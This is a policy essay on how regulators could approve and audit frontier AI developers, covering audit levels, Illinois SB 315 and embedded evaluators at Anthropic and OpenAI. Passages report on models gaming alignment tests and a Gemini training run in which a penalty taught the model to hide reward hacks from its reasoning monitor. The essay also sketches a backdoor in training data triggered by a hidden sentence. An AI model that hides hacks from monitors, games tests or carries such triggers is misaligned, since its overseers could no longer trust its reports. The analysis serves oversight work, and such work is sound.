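An approved company can usually repair a mistake by withdrawing an update or restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can't do this once it has published a model's weights, because other people have copies. Ball points out that developers of open-weight models often can't monitor how people use them, and that a malicious user can remove the built-in safeguards, frequently with very little computation.

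Surveillance contributes much less to an organization approval once a developer has published a model's weights, because a regulator could withdraw the company's privileges the next day and the model would remain in use. An approved developer should therefore not be able to publish the weights of a new frontier model on its own authority. The FRONTIER Act moves toward this by treating a weight release as an example of a substantial modification, but that would lead only to a new risk assessment and a public report.

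A regulator could review the release of model weights case by case without banning it. It could approve release for a model whose abilities were already widely available, and refuse it for one with a new ability to attack computer networks. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models, such as competition and open science, probably outweighed the added risks, but accepted that this could change.

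Developers outside the United States are harder to regulate. The FRONTIER Act would apply to companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a foreign company selling its models to Americans could fall under it. The United States could put pressure on a company that wanted American customers by barring it from the market if it didn't cooperate. But inspectors can't interview engineers or examine records in another country without permission, and Americans can download open weights from a company that does no business in the United States.

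Aviation regulators partly solve the problem of overseeing foreign companies by relying on each other's work. This avoids duplicated effort, but it can also spread a mistake, as it did when European regulators accepted the 737 MAX. It also requires both governments to run competent systems and trust each other. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning methods. An American regulator is unlikely to accept a Chinese approval of such a company, or to get enough access to assess the company itself. The regulator would have to rely on testing the model when it can't inspect a foreign developer.

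## How an AI developer could be examined and kept under watch

Even with full access to a developer, a regulator would have to decide what to inspect. EASA can audit a design company against Part 21, but AI has no comparable rulebook, so an appraiser would have to rely on records, interviews and repeated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked roughly this way when it reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in 2025, using internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

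### Seven things to inspect

During its pilot, the FDA learned more from measured results than from written procedures. The table lists one suggested measure for each part of a developer's safety work, and one way the developer could improve that number without making anything safer.

| What the appraiser inspects | Possible indicator | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Share of commitments with a dated record that the company met them | Write commitments so vague that any record satisfies them |
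| Evaluation practice | Share of reported test results that an outsider can reproduce | Report only the easy tests |
| Security | Number of people who can copy a model's weights without a second person's consent | Let several people use one account |
| Internal deployment | Share of the company's own AI use that its monitors cover | Leave research systems out of the total |
| Incident handling | Median time from an incident to its discovery | Search only where incidents are easy to find |
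| Staff independence | Share of written safety objections that someone outside the project answers | Encourage staff to object only in conversation |
| Authority to stop a release | Number of releases that safety staff delayed or changed | Set unrealistically early dates and then "delay" them |

A number can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. The employees may well have been right, but an outsider can't reproduce their opinions by rerunning a test.

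The number of incidents a company reports depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs for cases in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A fourth incident surfaced only in August 2026, while the company was gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An appraiser could test such a search by planting a few artificial incidents in the records and counting how many the company finds.

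Internal deployment belongs on the list because a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehavior, argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

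The last row of the table is probably the hardest to interpret. If safety staff have never delayed a release, they may have had no reason to, or they may have no real power. An appraiser would learn more by tracing a few disputed releases from the first objection to the final decision.

### Auditing the company at four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed proposal for this kind of examination. Outside experts would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

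Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which someone judges the whole from a part. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's chatbot refuses dangerous requests. It would be wrong to judge the company by that finding if hundreds of its employees use a version of the same model with no such safeguards.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

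| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; an organization chart and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
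| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

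Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

A regulator shouldn't grant privileges based on an AAL-1 audit, because the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure in practice. This is closer to what EASA does before it approves a design company. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would also be cheap for the largest developers, at 0.2 percent of $500 million in annual revenue.

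The proposal also deals with the speed of AI development better than a fixed audit cycle would. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. Auditors would review governance and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if auditing became common. That is a reason to look carefully at how auditors would be paid, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, suggests in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the auditors. ARI would also cap the share of an auditor's revenue that could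 come from one developer and require auditors to rotate.

A deeper objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a company's alignment tests because training taught it to game them. An auditor can still confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if the tests are poor, a favorable audit could give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

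Outsiders can also compare developers without auditing them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sends companies a questionnaire and publishes their answers. One question is whether the company commissioned outside tests before a release and who ran them. OpenAI answered that it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on its o3 model. Such answers make companies easy to compare, but a company can truthfully answer yes however little time it gave the testers. The answers also date from July 2025, several generations of models ago.

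For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to cover companies rather than individual releases and to be repeated periodically. But the companies took part voluntarily and decided which private information METR could publish.

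### Illinois requires an audit from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 7, 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

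Each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

The standard is compliance with the Act's requirements for safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Those frameworks must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and manages its internal use of them. MS Law Group says the auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps.

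This improves on the laws in California and New York, which MultiState reports were passed without their audit provisions. But it mostly tests whether a developer kept promises it wrote itself. Suppose one company promises to test its models once a year for help with biological weapons, and does. Another promises to run that test on every release and misses one of twelve. The first company would get the cleaner audit even though the second did eleven times as much testing.

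ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks that a company follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks that the framework is good enough. Under its plan, private auditors could eventually help with compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. SB 315 does little about adequacy. Its penalties are also small for the companies it covers. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a covered developer's revenue.

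### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. Sam Altman had also promised "employee level" access at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

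| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Its own assessments, with redactions in set categories | Ongoing |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Four months |
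| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Its findings, with possible redactions and delays | First phase covers one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | One report, with redactions and no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Six weeks |
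| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Continuing collaboration |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in agreed categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

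OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

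Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This unusual restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or rumor. It also lets OpenAI block publication of an accurate account of, say, a manager ignoring a warning, if nobody wrote the warning down. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

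Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny, and that seems fair. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator couldn't treat them as an independent check.

Two METR reports from November 5 show what deep access can achieve and what redactions can remove. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the speed of its research.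 Without access to that version, METR could not have told the public that the company had greater doubts than its public report suggested.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced for the embedded team. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's.

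### How far they resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily work, since in both cases outsiders sit near the people they examine, see decisions as they happen and can ask about a document the same day.

The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker on authority. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, can't send them home and can't ignore the agency's orders. Anthropic invited METR, and no law requires it to let METR stay. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. OpenAI's pilots are even easier to end, because the company can let the shorter ones expire. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

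Gyges also questions METR's independence and size. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR doesn't depend on one developer for its survival. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its staff at Anthropic are so better placed than Boeing's unit members, whose pay and promotions depended on the company they were checking.

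Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises a different concern. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the technology. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

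Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR can publish its conclusions and complain openly about redactions, and a company that expelled it would have to explain why. This is a useful deterrent, but only while the public is paying attention. ARI's plan would back the same kind of access with legal power, using government teams modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of big banks.

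### When developers change their own commitments

An appraisal of a company is much less useful if the company can later rewrite the commitments the appraiser examined. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* asserts that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years. It gives no details, and the companies' own documents show rather different kinds of changes.

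Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3 (February 2026) replaced this with a much more conditional commitment, partly because Anthropic thought a pause by one company would achieve little if others carried on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that any such change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly.

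Both companies published these changes and gave reasons, and a policy that never changed would soon be out of date. Still, both changes loosened a commitment that would have burdened the company most when competition was strongest. A regulator relying on the earlier versions would have counted on commitments that the companies later weakened.

OpenAI's promise about evaluators is a more recent case. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised, and Transluce's description of the pilot's terms supports this. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but points out that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment, made under a White House accord, and did not mention Altman's promise.

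SB 315 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This lets the public see when a developer weakens its framework but doesn't prevent it from doing so. EASA is stricter and requires a design company to get the agency's agreement before significantly changing how it manages design. An AI regulator could require the same for changes that weaken a safeguard or a condition for stopping, and let developers strengthen their frameworks without prior agreement.

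### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

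The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous and valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else. A company could also enforce the rules selectively against people who cause trouble. Both accounts could be partly true, since a dismissal can be justified under the rules and still frighten other employees into silence.

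An appraiser with access to the records could read what the researchers sent and what the policy said at the time, and check whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches in other departments the same way. It could also compare how many safety objections staff raised in the months before and after October. If objections fell sharply while the number of releases stayed the same, that would support the researchers' fear, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

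The case matters because embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. METR agreed to assess OpenAI's models only weeks after the dispute over Korbak's communications with it. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the company's secrets and its employees. SB 315 may help a little because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it strengthens duties to provide internal channels for whistleblowers.

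### Sanctions when the models are already in use

A regulator that found serious problems at an approved developer could limit its privileges or withdraw its approval. Either would affect future releases first. Suppose a developer that launches a model every 24 days, or about 15 a year, lost the right to release models without the regulator's review. If the regulator reviewed one model at a time and took eight weeks over each, the developer could launch only six a year. That would hurt a leading AI company far more than a $3 million fine, without taking anything away from its customers.

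An AI regulator would need separate powers over a developer and over the models it already has in use. Aviation regulators likewise treat a company's approval and the safety of its aircraft as different questions. After the second 737 MAX crash, they grounded the aircraft for many months, while Boeing kept its delegated authority for most other work.

ARI's plan would let the government, in an emergency, halt development, internal use or release, and recall a model from service. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The US government has already intervened less formally. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and persuaded OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6.

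Recalling a model that millions of people use could itself cause harm. A hospital might have built its appointment system on the model, and a sudden shutdown would affect its patients. A regulator would therefore want milder options. It could stop the developer from taking new customers, or order it to switch off risky features, such as control of a user's computer, or return to an earlier version. A developer that lost its approval would still have to repair security flaws, so it would need to keep permission to modify the model. None of these measures would affect copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

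A sanction limited to public releases would leave the company free to use its newest models internally. If the regulator had withdrawn approval because of weak security or poor monitoring, internal use might be the main danger, and the sanction would have to cover it too.

Returning to an earlier version works only if that version is sound. If the regulator has found that a developer's tests were unreliable, it has reason to doubt every release that the developer approved using them. The imaginary regulator described earlier reviews two of the 12 releases that each of its five developers makes a year. If it withdrew one developer's approval, it would have ten unreviewed releases to check from the past year alone. At eight team-weeks each, these would take 80 team-weeks, but its four teams have only about 12 to spare, so it would be tempted to leave a failing developer's approval in place.

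## What a good process can and cannot vouch for

An approval lets a regulator draw a conclusion about products it hasn't examined. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The company has a sound process for designing, testing and releasing products.
2. It followed that process for this product.
3. The process suits this kind of product.
4. Therefore, the product is safe.

The first of the FDA's three premises for its precertification pilot was that a company that consistently applies appropriate processes will make safe software. This premise combines several claims that need different evidence. An appraisal can provide good evidence that a company's process is sound, since appraisers can read the procedures and look at past work. It provides weaker evidence that staff will follow the process in the future, and very little that the process will suit a product nobody has designed yet. Even if all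 three claims are true, the product may still be unsafe, because a careful process prevents many errors but not all.

Small doubts add up. Suppose a regulator is 95 percent confident that the company's process is sound, and equally confident that the company followed it and that it suits the product. Suppose also that 95 percent of products made this way are safe. Multiplying the four figures gives about 81 percent. If each figure were 99 percent, the result would be 96 percent. The product's true chance of being safe is somewhat higher, because it could be safe even if one of the claims is false, but the company's process would not be the reason.

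### When a company doesn't follow its process

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under a quality system that TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved. European law has private firms like this check many device makers. PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. By the time French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, surgeons had given PIP implants to an estimated 300,000 or more women. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

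The process that TÜV Rheinland's auditors approved may have been sound, but PIP was using a different one. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Mas told police that employees hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone.

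The court held that European law did not generally require auditors to make unannounced visits, test products or search business records, although they had to act if they had evidence of a problem. EU rules now require auditors to visit without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

The PIP case suggests that an auditor should look for records that are hard to fake. If an AI developer says it runs two days of biology tests on every release, its computing logs should show two days of that work each time. The logs are better evidence if they come from a separate cloud provider.

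A company can also openly skip a step. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated earlier promises to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, the document in which developers usually publish this information. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. That may well be true, but without the card, outsiders had to take Google's word for it.

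### A penalty in the wrong place

Sometimes a developer departs from its own practice by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task properly. A model that is penalized for what it writes there may learn to take the shortcuts without mentioning them, so Google avoids such penalties. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

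Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

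A monitor that looked only for admissions of hacking in the model's reasoning would have missed 112 of every 1,000 hacks at the start and 364 at the end. A regulator that used mentions of hacking as a performance indicator would have recorded a large improvement while the model's behavior was getting worse.

It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any model it released. Google also investigated the mistake and published the results, as a well-run company should. Still, an appraiser who read Google's training policy would have found nothing wrong with it. The appraiser would have had to check that run's settings to find the mistake. Since a developer may carry out thousands of runs, it would make sense for software to compare each run's settings with the company's policy, and for the regulator to examine a sample of the results.

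### When the process doesn't suit the product

A company can follow a good process faithfully and still miss a danger, because the process was designed for earlier products. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which might allow it to keep warning signs out of the text that monitors read. CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not exist when Google released the model, so a developer could have run every available test and recorded the results perfectly without learning about it.

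A process can also fit a product poorly in an old, well-regulated industry. Boeing and the FAA followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX, and the aircraft still entered service with a dangerous flight-control function. The FDA had the same problem in its pilot program for medical software, because the right clinical tests depend heavily on the product.

A regulator can reduce this problem by limiting an approval to familiar kinds of work, as EASA does. It could also ask an AI developer to explain before each release how the new model differs from the ones its tests were designed for, though the developer can only list the differences it has noticed.

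### Why regulators judge the maker anyway

Reasoning from a company's process to the quality of its products can fail in many ways. Testing every product instead also has serious limits, especially when a fault is rare or hidden.

Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less often than about once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Regulators therefore also rely on how engineers designed the system, what they assumed and who checked their work.

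John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation safety, thinks a shortage of test flights is only part of the difficulty. His paper *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) examines the tests in which manufacturers fire dead birds into running jet engines. Experts have to judge how many birds to use, how large they should be, and whether the result reliably predicts what happens when an engine meets a real flock, because the test alone can't answer these questions.

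In *Trust and Technology* (2010), Downer argued that the FAA delegates so much work to manufacturers because the engineers who built an aircraft know things about it that never reach the documents. The regulator can't acquire all of this knowledge from outside, so it ends up judging whether the people who have it are trustworthy. On this account, hiring more government engineers would help but would not remove the need to trust the manufacturer's engineers.

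The argument applies at least as well to AI models, because faults can be hidden even from their developers. Suppose an employee secretly adds 200 examples to a model's training data that teach it to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular 12-word sentence. A million ordinary test questions would probably never include that sentence. But if the company logs every change to its training data and requires a second person to approve each one, an auditor has a reasonable chance of finding the 200 examples.

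Downer's work gives less support to the idea that judging the maker is reliable. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer attributes the safety of modern airliners largely to long experience with designs that change slowly. Manufacturers correct the causes of accidents and keep most of what has worked. Downer doubts that experts can be equally confident about other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, which lack this kind of experience. Frontier AI models lack it too, since developers replace them every few months. Regulators may have to judge AI developers because they can't fully judge the models, but they shouldn't expect the results to be as good as aviation's.

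### What studies of software companies have found

Researchers have tested part of the reasoning by studying whether the way software teams work is related to the number of defects in their products. Many of these studies use the Capability Maturity Model, a scale developed by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The scale runs from level 1, where an organization largely improvises, to level 5, where it measures its work and continually uses the results to improve.

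At Motorola in the 1990s, the quality of software projects improved by a factor of about two with each level, so a level 5 project would have about an eighth as many defects as a level 2 project. The improvement is plausible because level 3 introduces peer review, in which programmers check each other's work, and level 4 adds measures of how well the team catches defects at each stage. But the projects rated themselves, and the teams with the highest ratings may have had the fewest defects because they were the most capable, rather than because of their process.

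In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) examined 30 software products from one large company and found that those made with more mature processes were of higher quality. They also found that these processes took extra effort, but that having fewer defects to fix saved even more effort. This is encouraging for a regulator, because a company has a commercial reason to keep up such a process.

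A regulator cares more about dangerous defects than about the total number. A company could remove hundreds of trivial errors and leave the worst in place. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) raised this possibility in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* and described the earlier evidence as equivocal. They studied 7,545 defects from projects at a major software company and found that more mature processes significantly reduced the likelihood that a defect was severe. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems, but smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

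That last result is bad news for AI. A disciplined process may help a developer less with a vague goal, such as making a model encouraging without flattering people, than with an exact one, such as displaying a bank balance to two decimal places. A model can also cause harm without violating any written requirement, and the developer may then not count the behavior as a defect.

Quality also varies a lot among highly rated projects. Researchers analyzed 37 projects from four organizations, all at level 5, and found that only the size of the software significantly predicted quality. Their model's defect predictions were off by about 49 percent on average, so for a project with 100 defects, it might have predicted about 50 or 150. Even from the top rating, then, a regulator could infer fairly little about how many defects a particular product contained.

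Together, these studies make it likely that better processes produce better software, including software with fewer severe defects. That justifies considering a company's process when deciding where to concentrate reviews. But the studies compared ordinary software projects, mostly within single companies, and did not test whether a regulator could safely stop reviewing products from the companies with the best processes.

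### The argument for direct evidence

*Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report from the US National Research Council, took a stricter view of process evidence. It called for developers to state exactly what a system had to do, in what conditions and how reliably, and then to support each claim with evidence about the system itself. The burden of proof would be on the developer, who could not meet it just by following a respected process.

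The committee still wanted developers to have disciplined processes, partly so that the evidence would apply to the actual product. If nobody records which version of a program the engineers tested, for example, the results are of little use for judging the version on sale. The committee also thought testing alone was rarely enough for the most critical systems, and wanted developers to combine it with analysis of the design and code. It complained that there was too little good data on software failures to know which development methods worked best.

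Downer and the committee agree that tests can't establish very high reliability. Downer explains why regulators then turn to the people who made the product, but the committee would rather have developers build simpler systems and isolate the critical parts, so that they can support their claims directly.

An AI developer can sometimes restrict what a model is able to do instead of proving how it will behave. For example, it may be able to show that a model has no means of sending email, which is a claim about the software around the model. That is much simpler than showing that a model with access to email will never send a private message to the wrong person, which the developer probably can't do. But restrictions make the product less useful, and developers make money largely by giving models more to do.

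For other claims, the committee's standard is hard to meet. Engineers can't read a trained model line by line like an ordinary program, so much of the direct evidence has to come from tests. A regulator that demanded full proof of safe behavior could approve almost nothing, but accepting a good process as a substitute might excuse the developer from collecting evidence that was easy to get. A reasonable compromise is to use process evidence for what the developer can't test, but never in place of a test that the developer could practically run. For example, even an excellent record is a poor reason to skip a two-day test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

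### The radiology petition

Harrison.ai's October 2025 petition to the FDA is probably the closest recent test of whether a regulator will infer the quality of a new product from a company's earlier work. The petition covered four types of radiology software, which detect possible abnormalities, help diagnose them, do both, or identify urgent scans for a doctor to read first.

The type of a maker's earlier clearance would have determined which future products it could release without a new 510(k). Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a clearance for triage software would have counted only toward more triage software. A clearance for any of the other three types would have counted toward all three, because the FDA's special controls for them were largely the same. Existing quality rules would have remained in force.

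Federal Register (2025) lists the factors that the FDA generally considers before it exempts a type of device:

- The device has no significant history of false claims or inherent risks.
- Experts understand well what makes it safe and effective.
- Users can easily detect harmful changes in the device before they cause injury, or such changes would not materially increase the risk.
- Changes are unlikely to put the device in a different regulatory class.

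These factors concern the device rather than its maker. Harrison.ai was therefore asking the FDA to give a company's experience a role it did not normally have in these decisions. The law treats a petition as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, Harrison.ai submitted the petition on October 22, 2025, and the FDA refused it in a letter dated April 1, 2026, 19 days before the deadline.

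Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the FDA gave both legal and public-interest reasons. In discussing the earlier clearances, the FDA separated several of the claims that a company approval depends on. It doubted that a clearance proves a maker's proficiency. Carey reports that it also said a clearance does not establish that the same development process would suit the maker's next device, or that the maker would necessarily use that process again. The petition had offered no evidence for either conclusion.

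The agency's main examples concerned whether a company's process suits a particular product. Testing software that finds suspicious areas requires different methods from testing software that scores how suspicious an area is. A new medical use may also require different clinical expertise, different patient data and a different way of establishing the correct diagnosis. For example, a company that knows how to assemble a good collection of wrist fracture X-rays may not know how to do the same for mammograms.

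Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would notice if the software changed for the worse, because they look at the images too. The FDA disagreed, because when software marks an area of a mammogram as suspicious, the radiologist often can't tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. The FDA also objected that makers would decide for themselves what monitoring was proportionate to the risk, and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate each plan.

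### What the holds on earlier submissions show

The most direct evidence in the case is that the FDA put every submission for one type of device on hold, including many from makers with an earlier authorization. At first sight, this suggests that experience made no difference.

The evidence is a little weaker than that. Carey describes these as submissions that the FDA eventually cleared, so the makers must have resolved the problems. A hold means that the agency wanted better evidence, not that it found the software would have harmed patients. Because the FDA put every submission on hold, we can't tell from the figure whether experienced makers had smaller problems than newcomers or fixed them more quickly.

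The FDA and Harrison.ai also describe the finding slightly differently. The FDA says performance testing was among the reasons for the hold in every case, while Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* gives it as the reason in most cases.

Still, the finding was a good reason to refuse this petition. A regulator deciding whether to stop checking experienced makers would want to see that at least some of them usually get the evidence right without its help. The FDA could not point to any submission for this type of device that had gone through without a hold. If the agency asks for too much, as Harrison.ai argues, it should ask less of everyone rather than exempt the makers who have already been through the process once.

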